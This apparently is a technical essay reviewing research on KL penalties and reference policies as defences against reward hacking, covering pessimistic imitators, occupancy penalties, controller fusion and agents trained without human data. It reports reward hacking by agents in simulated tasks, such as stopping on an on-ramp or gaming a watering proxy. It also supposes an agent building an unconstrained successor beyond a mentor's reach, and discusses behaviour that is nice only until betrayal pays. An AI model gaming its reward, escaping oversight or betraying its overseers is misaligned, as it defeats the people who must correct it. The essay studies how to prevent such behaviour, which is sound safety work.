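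Some evidence also favours the penalty. *GUI-Libra* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, compared training without a penalty to training with a small one (a coefficient of 0.005 for 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for 3-billion-parameter models). Without the penalty, the policies lost variety early and overfitted. With it, scores on single recorded steps better predicted whether the agent would complete whole tasks online. This makes an agent easier to evaluate before release, though that is a smaller benefit than preventing acts that no person would perform.

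All these experiments measured hacking or task success, and none estimated how far the policies were from real human behavior. The results are consistent with Cohen and colleagues' practical warning but can't show that an imitator's uncertainty is the cause. If people sometimes take shortcuts, a flawed reward combined with an accurate imitator would produce much the same results.

### An imitator that asks for help

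Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL penalty but changing the imitator. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over its hypotheses, so one unlikely hypothesis is enough to give a strange act some probability. Their pessimistic imitator instead gives each act the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. It comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021).

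The method ranks hypotheses by their current weight to decide which are plausible. It keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it, where α is a small number the designer chooses. The lowest probabilities that the plausible hypotheses give each action usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

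Suppose an imitator of teachers has three hypotheses, with weights of 70%, 28% and 2%, and α is 0.01, so it keeps all three:

| | Answer | Ask a question | Stay silent | Request help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis (70%) | 90% | 10% | 0% | – |
| Second hypothesis (28%) | 80% | 20% | 0% | – |
| Third hypothesis (2%) | 50% | 10% | 40% | – |
| Ordinary Bayesian imitator | 86.4% | 12.8% | 0.8% | – |
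| Pessimistic imitator | 50% | 10% | 0% | 40% |

An agent that always stays silent has a KL divergence of 4.8 nats from the ordinary imitator, well within a budget of 10 nats. The silent agent's divergence from the pessimistic imitator is infinite, because two plausible hypotheses assign silence zero probability. The pessimistic imitator has to request help 40% of the time here, because it has not yet identified the correct hypothesis.

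#### Why the guarantee carries over to people

If the true description of the demonstrator is among the hypotheses the imitator keeps, then the imitator's probability for any act is at most the demonstrator's own. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so ln(agent/imitator) is at least ln(agent/demonstrator) for every act. Averaging over what the agent does gives

**KL(agent, demonstrator) ≤ KL(agent, pessimistic imitator)**

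An agent within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the real demonstrator, so the bound on rare events applies with the demonstrator's probabilities. The agent still can't do anything the demonstrator would never do. The program that waits for 2030 no longer helps the reward-seeker, because a single hypothesis can lower the probability of an act but can't raise it above the probability the others assign.

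Keeping the true hypothesis requires a small α. Cohen and colleagues show that the imitator keeps it at every step with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times that hypothesis's initial weight. If the true program is 50 bits long and the designer accepts a 1% risk of losing it, α has to be below about 10^-17. A program that described a person would be vastly longer, so α would have to be much smaller still. The imitator would then consider many more hypotheses and could request help much more often.

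The requests become rarer over time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum of the cubed request probabilities over all time is finite. The number of requests can still grow without limit. For example, a request probability of 1/√t at step t meets this condition and gives about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

They also built a small example in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients. For each recommendation, the agent makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, using probabilities fixed for each client. A client who gathers strong enough evidence that the recommendations follow the wrong probabilities leaves for good. The imitator started with about half a million hypotheses about the travel agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left.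 Clients wanted a recommendation at three in every eight steps, so it asked for help with about 4% of recommendations.

#### Why nobody could use it

The example works because the list of hypotheses is short, simple and certain to include the truth, but no such list exists for human behaviour. Restricting the hypotheses to programs that run in a fixed time per input symbol makes the imitator computable in principle, but it would still have to weigh far too many programs to be practical. When Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024, they had no practical version to test, and no leading language model used anything like this method.

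An obvious approximation is to train several imitators and use the lowest probability that any of them assigns to an act. Cohen and colleagues think this may be a step in the right direction but are reluctant to recommend it where a mistake could be catastrophic. Networks trained on the same data can make the same errors, and if they all assign too much probability to a harmful act, the lowest of their estimates is still too high.

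*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a related method that can run on existing models. It picks one of several models at random, samples an output from it, and computes the probability of that output under every model. The strictest version accepts the output with a probability equal to the lowest of these values divided by their average. If an answer has a probability of 10% under two models and 0.001% under a third, it has about a 0.015% chance of being accepted when sampled. After a set number of rejections, the method gives no answer. A designer who trusts more of the models can replace the lowest probability with the average of the lowest few, which leads to fewer rejections but weaker protection.

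Abstaining also limits what an agent can achieve. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion objects that the plan works only until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another points out that people can recognise a good result, such as a win at chess or a cure for malaria, even when it depends on steps they would never have considered. A pessimistic imitator might block those steps or ask a person who doesn't know whether to take them. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this. They expect their method to allow performance somewhat above human level without catastrophe, but say they have no plan for the very best performance.

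In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) try to avoid imitation altogether. Their agent maximises reward directly, but trusted mentors take over at random times to explore, and also whenever the agent's expected reward falls too low. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. The agent learns from long experience that familiar situations give high rewards. In a new situation it can't rule out −L, so its expected reward drops and a mentor takes over.

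They prove that if L is large enough, the agent will never bring about an event with a short description before a mentor has. The required L doubles with every extra bit in the description, so if the description and a fixed overhead come to 50 bits, L has to be about 10^15. The proven limit on how often mentors must take over for safety grows in proportion to L. When L is 10^15, that limit is too high to be reassuring, although the true number could be much lower.

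Like the pessimistic imitator, this agent isn't computable. It also treats harmless and harmful novelty alike, so it can't be the first to achieve something that none of its mentors could. And it might build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor who later took over the original agent could be unable to stop that successor.

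## Have penalties toward hand-built reference policies prevented reward hacking?

Engineers working on traffic, medicine or robotics often have a reference policy that didn't come from imitating people, such as a feedback rule or a scripted controller. In simulated tasks, penalties for departing from these policies prevented the worst reward hacking. But the usual penalty, which applies to differences in actions, often left the agent performing little better than the reference policy. Penalising differences in the situations the agent reached worked better.

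The main evidence comes from *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), which compares the two kinds of penalty in four simulated tasks and also reports on training a chatbot.

### A definition that depends on the reference policy

A proxy reward usually looks sensible because it tracks the true reward in the behaviour its designers have in mind. Among ordinary drivers, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter journey times. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy reasonable if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the situations and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking happens when training on such a proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the reference policy.

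The definition doesn't limit how wrong the proxy can be where the reference policy never goes. And if the reference policy is bad, a new policy can also be bad without counting as reward hacking. For example, if a reference driver crashes on half of its trips, an otherwise identical policy that crashes on 49% of them does not count as reward hacking.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem uses the occupancy measure, which is the distribution of situations and actions that a policy actually visits over time. Write χ² for the chi-squared divergence between the new policy's occupancy measure and the reference policy's. Write true(·) and proxy(·) for a policy's average true and proxy reward, and σ for the standard deviation of each reward under the reference policy. Then

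**( true(new) − true(ref) ) / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [ ( proxy(new) − proxy(ref) ) / σ_proxy − √( (1 − r²) × χ² ) ]**

The new policy earns more true reward than the reference policy if its gain in proxy reward is large enough relative to how far its behavior departs from the reference policy's, and if it visits only states that the reference policy sometimes visits.

We can prove the theorem by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The difference between the proxy and r times the true reward then has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under the reference policy times √χ². So the proxy gain can exceed r times the true gain by at most √(1 − r²) × √χ², and rearranging gives the theorem.

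The same inequality limits the rescaled proxy gain to √χ². The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement only if the policy achieves more than √(1 − r²) of the largest gain possible at that divergence. This fraction is 60% at a correlation of 0.8 and 95% at 0.3. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, at every correlation between 0 and 1, there are tasks where a better policy exists but no policy meets this condition.

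The theorem doesn't require the reference policy to be human-like, but its guarantee is relative to how well the reference performs. An agent that slightly outperforms a random driver meets the same guarantee as one that slightly outperforms an expert. A corollary shows that if the reference policy is near-optimal, the new policy is too, provided the right-hand side of the theorem isn't negative.

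### Where the references came from

Here are the four tasks outside language:

| Task | Proxy reward | What an agent without a penalty does |
|---|---|---|
| Merging cars onto a highway | Average speed of all cars | Stops on the on-ramp, so highway traffic never has to let anyone in |
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Health and economic outcomes, without the political cost | Keeps strict lockdowns even when infections are low |
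| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | Low treatment cost | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health |
| Watering tomatoes in a small grid | Number of tomatoes that look watered | Stands at a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered |

The amount of human behaviour in the reference policies varied:

- For traffic, Laidlaw and colleagues generated data with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard approximation of human driving, and trained a network to imitate it. The network learned from a model of drivers, not from recordings of them.
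- For the pandemic, they trained a network to imitate a mixture of hand-specified strategies and ones that governments had really used.
- For insulin, the network imitated a PID controller, a feedback rule that responds to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The simulator's designers had tuned the controller, but it doesn't copy any person's decisions.
- For the tomatoes, they trained a policy on the true reward and then made it act randomly 10% of the time. This reference contains no human behaviour, but designers who knew the true reward well enough to build it wouldn't need a proxy.

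### What the penalties achieved

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best strength found for each penalty:

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.4 | −29.57 | −599 | 2.35 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Best occupancy penalty | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
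| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Both kinds of penalty prevented the collapse in true reward. In the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks, the agents started training as copies of the reference policy, but without a penalty they still ended up far worse than it. Language models tend to stay near their starting point during reinforcement learning, but evidently not every kind of agent does.

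The KL penalty on actions gave almost no improvement over the reference policy in the pandemic task and none in the glucose task. It closed 18% of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward in the tomato task, and 70% in the traffic task. The best occupancy penalty closed 84% of the gap in the traffic task, 21% in the pandemic task and 86% in the glucose task. In the tomato task it beat training on the true reward, so the result of training on the true reward isn't a strict upper limit.

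Human behaviour in the reference policy doesn't explain where the penalties worked. The occupancy penalty achieved one of its largest improvements when the reference was the insulin controller, and its smallest, relative to the available gap, when the reference included real government decisions. Four very different tasks can't establish a general pattern, but they show that a reference policy can be useful without copying people.

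#### How hard was it to find the right strength?

In the traffic environment, a small change in the action penalty's KL coefficient separated failure from success. With a coefficient of 0.0001, the true reward was −45,700. Raising it to 0.00025 gave the best result, −1,330, and raising it further to 0.01 gave −2,110, close to the reference policy's −2,280.

For glucose, none of the 14 penalty strengths tested brought the median true reward up to the reference policy's. The typical run was therefore reward hacking at every strength, by the definition above, although the gap at the best strength was well within the variation between runs.

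An occupancy penalty needs tuning too. The best glucose result used a chi-squared penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. At 0.05, the true reward fell to −113,300, well below the reference policy's. In theory, a very strong penalty should make the agent match the reference policy, so this failure probably comes from imperfect training rather than the objective.

Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strengths using the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that developers can't do this in practice because they don't have the true reward. The table therefore shows what each penalty can achieve with good tuning, and a developer who had to guess the strength might do much worse.

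### Similar actions, different situations

In the glucose task, Laidlaw and colleagues found a policy whose actions stayed close to the reference policy's. It was only somewhat more likely to give slightly less insulin, but over time these small reductions left the simulated patient with glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

A simplified version shows how the two kinds of penalty differ. A level moves up or down by one unit at each of 1,000 steps, and the reference policy chooses the direction at random. One new policy chooses "down" 55% of the time. Another keeps the level steady by undoing every move away from the starting point. Their KL divergences from the reference policy are:

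| New policy | Total over all actions | Between the levels visited |
|---|---|---|
| Leans down | 5.0 nats | about 2.1 nats |
| Holds steady | 347 nats | about 2.7 nats |

The policy that leans down differs from the reference policy by only 0.005 nats per step, but it finishes more than 50 units low in 94% of runs, compared with 5% for the reference policy. A penalty on actions that is strong enough to discourage this drift is about 70 times as large for the steady policy as for the one that leans down. A penalty on the levels visited is about the same for both policies, so the reward can determine which one scores higher. Neither penalty contains any information about which levels are healthy.

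The earlier bound on rare events still holds, since it uses the total divergence over all actions. The KL divergence between the situations the two policies visit cannot exceed that total. But action penalties can't distinguish between a small bias that accumulates and a large change of method that leads to familiar situations.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a general version of this weakness. For any correlation strictly between 0 and 1, and for essentially any penalty on the average divergence between actions, they construct a task in which some policy scores better than the reference policy on the penalised objective but earns less true reward.

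In this construction, an agent following the reference policy has a small chance at each step of falling from a good situation into a worse one, from which it can never return. The new policy doubles that chance. If the chance rises from 1% to 2%, the KL divergence is only 0.004 nats per step, but the probability of still being in the good situation after 100 steps drops from 37% to 13%.

For any fixed penalty, the proof constructs a task long enough that the penalty fails. This doesn't rule out a penalty that works in a particular environment, but a strength that works for short tasks can't be relied on for longer ones.

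### Why chatbots are different

For text generation, the two ways of measuring KL divergence agree. A partly written answer can only be produced by choosing its tokens in order, so it contains every choice that led to it. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between occupancy measures therefore equals the sum of the KL divergences at each token, with later tokens discounted in the same way in both. If the whole answer counts as a single action, the two measurements also agree for chi-squared divergence.

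The proof also assumes that actions have predictable results and that no two sequences of actions lead to the same situation. Text generation meets both conditions, but few other environments do. A car can reach the same position through many combinations of steering and braking, and other drivers add chance. The usual penalty is therefore less effective for an agent acting in the world than for a chatbot, because limiting the agent's actions is a less reliable way to limit where it ends up.

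Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two measures to differ for language models that use tools or hold long conversations. Whether they do depends on what counts as the situation. If it is the full transcript, including everything the tools return, the tools' contribution cancels and the measures agree. They differ if the situation is the state of a computer or a company's accounts, which many different transcripts could produce.

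Even for a chatbot, the usual KL penalty wasn't fully reliable. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model against a small reward model and treated a much larger one as the true reward. The starting model's true reward was 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16. The best KL penalty raised it to 16.81, and the best chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94.

A separate judge, GPT-4o mini, then compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's. With the KL penalty, the median win rate was 51.5%, but one of the five runs hacked the reward and won only 11.9% of comparisons. With the chi-squared penalty, every run won between 52% and 54%.

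### Measuring where an agent goes

Occupancy penalties are harder to compute than action penalties because nobody can write down exactly how often a policy will reach each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the penalty with a second network, called a discriminator, which learns to tell the new policy's situations and actions from the reference policy's. Its output estimates the logarithm of how many times more often the new policy visits each combination of situation and action than the reference policy does. The training algorithm lowers the reward for combinations the new policy visits much more often. Developers have to keep running the reference policy in the environment to train the discriminator.

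When Liu and colleagues repeated these experiments, they found that the discriminator received too little training. The agents still visited some situations that the reference policy never reached, where a perfect discriminator would have made the penalty infinite. Training the discriminator more thoroughly substantially reduced those visits.

They also changed the objective. Their agent assumes that the true reward is the worst one that has a given correlation r with the proxy. If the proxy has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the agent maximises

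**r × proxy(new) − √(1 − r²) × √( χ² − proxy(new)² )**

Policies trained this way did better in the worst case than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and remained competitive on the true reward. But the worst-case scores leave out runs that reach situations the reference policy never visits, where the proxy could be most wrong.

The new method also needs a value for r. Liu and colleagues tried several and kept the one with the best worst-case score. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. This procedure avoids using the true reward, but it doesn't measure the real correlation. Their guarantee is again only a lower limit on the improvement over the reference policy.

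### Letting the controller act

Robotics has many hand-written controllers that could serve as reference policies. Rana and colleagues worked with two. One steers a mobile robot by treating its goal as an attracting force and obstacles as repelling ones. The other moves a robot arm to a target. The researchers made both cautious by calibrating them and adding scripted conditions to avoid unsafe behaviour.

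They decided against a KL penalty towards these controllers because a strong penalty can stop the robot from improving on a mediocre controller, and because they think the penalty offers limited safety guarantees during training. A penalty affects the robot only through what it learns, so it doesn't block a dangerous action that an inexperienced policy is about to take.

Their alternative, Bayesian Controller Fusion, lets the controller influence each action directly. The learned policy and the controller each propose a bell curve over possible actions, and the robot samples from the normalised product of the two. The average of the resulting curve is

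**( policy's average × controller's variance + controller's average × policy's variance ) / ( sum of the variances )**

so the more certain of the two has more influence. Suppose the policy proposes a speed of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the controller proposes 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The combined average is 0.28. If the policy's standard deviation later falls to 0.05, the combined average rises to 0.95.

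The method estimates the policy's uncertainty by training several copies and measuring both each copy's own uncertainty and how much their outputs differ. The outputs tend to differ more in unfamiliar situations, which gives the controller more control. Rana and colleagues report that the method sped up learning and substantially outperformed the controllers.

These experiments did not test reward hacking, since the researchers didn't deliberately give the robots a flawed reward. If they had, all the copies might have learned the same hack. In that case, their agreement would have increased the robot's certainty, and the controller would have lost its influence just when the robot needed it. The method seems better suited to preventing accidents by an inexperienced policy than to stopping an experienced one from exploiting a bad reward.

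### What happens with a worse reference?

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) used the same four tasks with mostly weaker reference policies. Their traffic and glucose references imitated only a few demonstrations by the driving model and the insulin controller. Their tomato reference had learned to water only some of the tomatoes, and the pandemic reference was unchanged.

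They favored the penalties by using the true reward to choose both the type of occupancy penalty and its strength. Even so, they conclude that their reference policies weren't good enough for any of these penalties to work well. A penalty strong enough to stop the agent from exploiting the proxy also keeps it close to a poor policy. In versions of the method that also learned from preferences, replacing the reference policy with the latest trained policy after each round didn't help substantially.

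Their own method uses the reference policy for comparison instead. It trains an agent on the proxy, collects preferences between that agent's behaviour and the reference policy's, and corrects the proxy where it gave too much reward. The preferences were simulated using the true reward, not collected from people. The method outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks, and results were largely unchanged when the reference was a randomly initialised network. A bad policy can therefore help reveal errors in a reward even when an agent shouldn't stay close to it.

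This suggests that penalties need a good reference policy, but it isn't a controlled test, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also shortened the training and rearranged the tomato grid to make the task harder. In the tomato task, they saw reward hacking on the original proxy only when training began from random weights instead of from the reference policy.

Cornelisse and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the reference policy's quality by varying the amount of human driving data used to build it, but their reward wasn't known to be hackable. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the quality of a hand-built reference policy while keeping the task, the flawed reward and the training the same.

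## What would the reference policy have to be for an agent trained from scratch?

The hand-built reference policies worked because engineers already knew what a sensible dose of insulin or a safe gap between cars was. When an agent has to learn everything from its own experience, engineers don't have that knowledge for most of what it will do, and it has no human text to imitate. Its reference policy would have to make disasters much less likely than the useful discoveries its designers hope for, and the candidates that come closest all rely on what people already know about danger.

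### Who wants to train agents this way?

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that AI systems will soon learn mainly by interacting with the world. They argue that if human experts score an agent's actions before seeing the consequences, the agent can't discover strategies that the experts underrate. They want rewards to come from measured results, such as exam scores, carbon dioxide levels or a user's resting heart rate. Their agents would keep learning for years and might reason in something other than human language.

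"Welcome to the Era of Experience" doesn't rule out human data. One of its examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians and then generated 100 million more.

Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to go further. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, a page by two of its investors, Huang and Lin, describes the design as "No pre-training. No imitation." In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel and learning from experience to a renewable one. According to Fortune (2026), he has a reputation for dogmatism about reinforcement learning and has argued that it is the only way for AI to surpass human knowledge.

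The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of about $5 billion, and Sovereign AI, the British government's AI investment fund, also invested. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that four of the six are former DeepMind colleagues of Silver's. The company seems to have published no results as of that report, in September, so any discussion of its reference policy is about a design rather than a working system.

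Silver and Sutton accept that learning from experience will increase some risks. An agent that pursues long-term goals on its own gives people fewer chances to intervene, and one that doesn't think in human terms may be harder to interpret.

### What disappears along with the human data?

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on making this kind of agent safe, agrees with Silver and Sutton about where AI is heading but expects the result to be far more dangerous than they do. His *Foom & Doom 2* describes "brain-like" agents, which learn with the same algorithmic tricks as a human brain. They have more in common with MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned games by planning and trial and error, than with a language model.

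Byrnes's argument starts from an odd feature of pretraining, which is that it turns observations of what people do directly into behaviour. When a language model observes that the next letter is "a", training makes it write "a" in that context. But if an agent trained only by reward sees someone queueing for ice cream, it learns that queueing leads to ice cream, and it will join the queue only if it already wants some. Such an agent could understand people extremely well without adopting any of their norms.

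To show how much pretraining contributes, Byrnes offers partly made-up probabilities that a model will produce a correct proof of a difficult theorem. Converting them into nats shows how much KL divergence a policy would need to produce the proof every time, with each stage as its reference:

| Stage of training | Probability of a correct proof | KL divergence needed for certainty |
|---|---|---|
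| Random weights | 10^-50 | 115 nats |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 6.9 nats |
| After training on preferences | 1% | 4.6 nats |
| After training on checkable problems | 30% | 1.2 nats |

On these figures, pretraining does about 95% of the work.

Byrnes makes a similar argument about good behaviour. Some of a pretrained model's behaviour is nice and stays nice, some is nice only until there is an opportunity for betrayal, and some is incoherent. Training on preferences removes most of the incoherent behaviour, but it can't change the ratio of the other two kinds, because they look the same to whoever is scoring them. This is an instance of the earlier result that equally rewarded outcomes keep the odds they had under the reference policy. Kindness in human text is seldom part of a plan to betray someone, so language models start with a favourable ratio. A brain-like agent isn't pretrained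 on such text. Byrnes's diagram shows the behaviour that stays nice in green, and for these agents "There would never be any green in the first place".

The formula implies only that an agent trained without human data doesn't inherit a favourable ratio, not that its ratio will be terrible. To reach that stronger conclusion, Byrnes also claims that an agent that cooperates because it usually benefits from cooperating will stop whenever it doesn't benefit. The CoinRun agents are a partial counterexample, since they kept running to the right even when this no longer brought them any reward. Habits of cooperation might persist in the same way, although I expect them to be weaker in an agent that works out each plan afresh.

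### What does the reference policy have to provide?

The bound on rare events depends on the probability of disaster under the reference policy, so that probability has to be tiny, even in situations the agent gets into that the reference policy may hardly ever reach by itself. For example, a lane-keeping program can be very safe on a dry motorway but steer badly on ice. Once the agent has found a way onto the ice that incurs only a small KL penalty, any remaining protection depends on what the program would do there.

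The reference policy has to make useful behaviour likely enough for its reward to outweigh the KL penalty. Suppose the proof earns one unit of reward. If the reference has random weights, producing the proof adds 115 nats of KL divergence, so the reward exceeds the penalty only when beta is below about 0.009. With a pretrained reference, a beta of 0.14 is low enough.

Where the reference policy has no basis for a judgement, it should put its probability on stopping or asking for help. An untrained network spreads its probability over all actions, so the KL penalty on dangerous actions is small in the situations that nobody has checked. Stopping must also be safe, which it is not for an aircraft in flight.

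The proxy reward also has to track the true reward in the situations that the reference policy visits. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem shows how demanding this is when the two rewards are only weakly correlated. Starting from scratch adds a difficulty, because a reference policy that moves at random will almost never finish treating a patient or building a bridge. Developers therefore can't use its behaviour to check whether the proxy scores those outcomes correctly.

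An agent that learns for years will outgrow a fixed reference policy, and developers will want to replace that policy with a newer one. They would have to examine each replacement before adopting it. If a policy completes n independent trials without a failure, developers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show at that confidence level that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million trials without a failure for each replacement.

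### Ranking discoveries above disasters

These conditions conflict. Suppose a useful plan consists of 30 choices, each of which the reference policy would make one time in ten. The whole plan then has a probability of 10^-30, and making it certain requires a KL divergence of 69 nats. A disaster that needs only 12 such choices has a probability of 10^-12 and requires 27.6 nats. Any KL budget large enough to allow the plan therefore also allows the disaster.

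The example is realistic because original work tends to take many steps, each of which makes it less probable, whereas wrecking something can take only a few.

Changing the size of the budget doesn't help. The reference policy has to make the plan likelier than the disaster. Here is what happens if the two probabilities change places:

| | Plan 10^-30, disaster 10^-12 | Plan 10^-12, disaster 10^-30 |
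|---|---|---|
| KL divergence that makes the plan certain | 69 nats | 27.6 nats |
| Ceiling on the disaster with that KL budget | none | 41% |
| Ceiling on the disaster with a fixed penalty | none | 10^-18 |

(The last row assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the plan earns 1 and ordinary behaviour earns 0, and that beta is just low enough to make the plan as likely as ordinary behaviour.)

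With a KL budget, even the right ranking only limits the probability of disaster to 41%, because the limit falls very slowly as the disaster gets rarer under the reference policy. Lowering the limit to 1% would take a reference policy that gives the disaster a probability of about 10^-1230. A quantilizer and a fixed penalty with bounded rewards both make much better use of the ranking.

If the ranking is wrong, the reward has to correct it. A beta of about 0.0145 is low enough for the plan in the first column. At that beta, the disaster stays less likely than the plan only if the disaster's proxy reward is below 0.4, and it is a million times less likely only if that reward is below 0.2. Developers who could rely on a proxy to score every disaster that low would have much less need for a reference policy.

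A reference policy that imitates people gives many good outcomes low probability. In the earlier objection about Sudoku, suppose an imitator of a human solver fills in each of 50 empty cells correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. It would complete the puzzle about 14 times in a million attempts. A quantilizer needs a q about that small to solve the puzzle reliably, and it could then be up to 70,000 times as likely as the imitator to commit a harmful act.

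AlphaGo's best-known move is a real example of one that a KL penalty toward human play would discourage. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, AlphaGo's 37th move astonished the commentators. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo estimated that a human player would choose it about one time in 10,000. A policy that always chose it would have a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from human play at that move. If the move raised the chance of winning by two percentage points (an invented figure) and a win gave a reward of 1, it would be worth playing only at a beta below about 0.002.

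A blunder that human players make one time in 10,000 also adds 9.2 nats, so the penalty can't distinguish brilliant moves from terrible ones. In Go, the result of the game can. An agent that runs a business or a laboratory may not have a signal as reliable as that.

Silver and Sutton write that agents built on human data can't go beyond existing human knowledge. A KL penalty toward a reference policy trained on human data sets a softer limit. It penalizes behavior that is unlikely under that policy, and a developer can allow novel behavior by lowering beta far enough, but this also weakens the penalty on all other unlikely behavior.

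### Testing the candidates

#### Doing nothing

A policy that never acts would not work as the reference, although it looks like the safest choice, because the KL penalty would be infinite for every action. Designers would have to let the reference act occasionally. Suppose it does nothing 99% of the time and otherwise picks one of 100 actions at random. Every action then adds 9.2 nats to the penalty, so a careful 200-step repair is penalized 200 times as much (1,842 nats) as a single act of sabotage.

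Doing nothing can also be disastrous. When a car is rolling towards a wall, braking adds 9.2 nats to the KL divergence, while failing to brake adds almost nothing.

Research on side effects faced a related problem in choosing a baseline, the state of the world against which an agent's effects are measured. *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent does best by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

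If the baseline is the starting state instead, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that other people make, such as a customer eating a dish of sushi. Comparing each action with inaction from that moment onwards removes both incentives, but then the rolling car's crash can count as normal unless the comparison also includes the action's delayed effects.

A KL penalty on actions gives the agent no reason to put the vase back, since that action is penalised too. An occupancy penalty could give it one, because it favours the situations that inaction would have produced.

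This reference is safe only if the designers are right that inaction is harmless. A robot arm at rest does no harm, but patients can suffer if a nurse does nothing.

#### A hand-written controller

If the reference policy is a controller, engineers supply the knowledge of danger directly. In simulated tasks, penalties that kept the agent close to such controllers prevented the worst reward hacking. Engineers can also program a controller to stop whenever a sensor reading leaves the tested range, so it can refuse to act quite reliably.

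Most controllers output a single action, though, and a KL penalty needs a probability for every action, so someone has to add a spread. Suppose an insulin controller recommends 5 units and its designers turn that into a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 unit. Normal policies of the same width centred on 0 and 10 units both diverge from it by 12.5 nats, though one may be much more dangerous. A lopsided spread would fix this if the designers know whether too much or too little insulin is more dangerous.

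The bigger obstacle for a general agent is coverage. Engineers can write a controller for insulin dosing because the task is narrow and they understand it, but nobody knows how to write one for running a laboratory.

#### A few demonstrations

If nobody can write the rule down, perhaps experts can demonstrate it. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) studies penalties towards policies cloned from small sets of demonstrations. The clone is usually a neural network that outputs a bell curve over actions in each situation. The curve should widen as situations become less familiar, but Rudner and colleagues found that it narrows. In a task where a simulated robot hand opens a door, the curve's variance fell almost to zero away from the experts' paths. Training fits the network only to the demonstrations, so nothing keeps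 the curve wide elsewhere.

The clone is therefore most certain in situations the experts never demonstrated, and the more certain it is, the larger the penalty for a given departure from it. Suppose the agent's average action differs from the clone's by 0.5. If both action distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, the divergence is 0.5 nats. If both have a standard deviation of 0.01, it is 1,250 nats, and the penalty pulls the agent strongly towards the clone's bad guess.

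Rudner and colleagues also prove that the training gradients grow without limit as the clone's variance shrinks, which can make learning slow and unstable. Setting a minimum variance keeps the gradients bounded but still leaves the agent tied to the clone's guesses. Replacing the bell curve with a heavier-tailed distribution reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

Their remedy is to build the reference policy from a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from similarity to known examples and becomes less certain far from them. Agents trained with it significantly outperformed the best earlier methods on walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

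The aim was faster and better learning, however, and the wide distribution that helps learning is a weakness for safety. Far from the demonstrations, the Gaussian process spreads probability over a wide range of actions, so almost any action incurs only a small KL penalty. With a standard deviation of 1, an equally wide policy centred two units away adds only 2 nats of KL divergence, whether its actions are clever or destructive. The wide distribution correctly reflects uncertainty, but it gives the agent more freedom in the same situations where a pessimistic imitator would ask for help.

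Either way, the knowledge of danger comes from the experts and covers little beyond what they demonstrate. For example, twenty recordings of a hand opening a door don't show what to do when a child is standing behind it.

#### A language model as the reference for another agent

The reference policy for an agent trained from random weights could be a language model pretrained on human text, which describes far more dangers than any set of demonstrations could include.

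In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, Hu and Sadigh (2023) described positions in the cooperative card game Hanabi in words, used a language model to score how well each possible move fitted a written instruction, and regularised a game-playing agent towards the resulting policy. The agent learned conventions that fitted the instruction, and people coordinated with it better when they knew the instruction.

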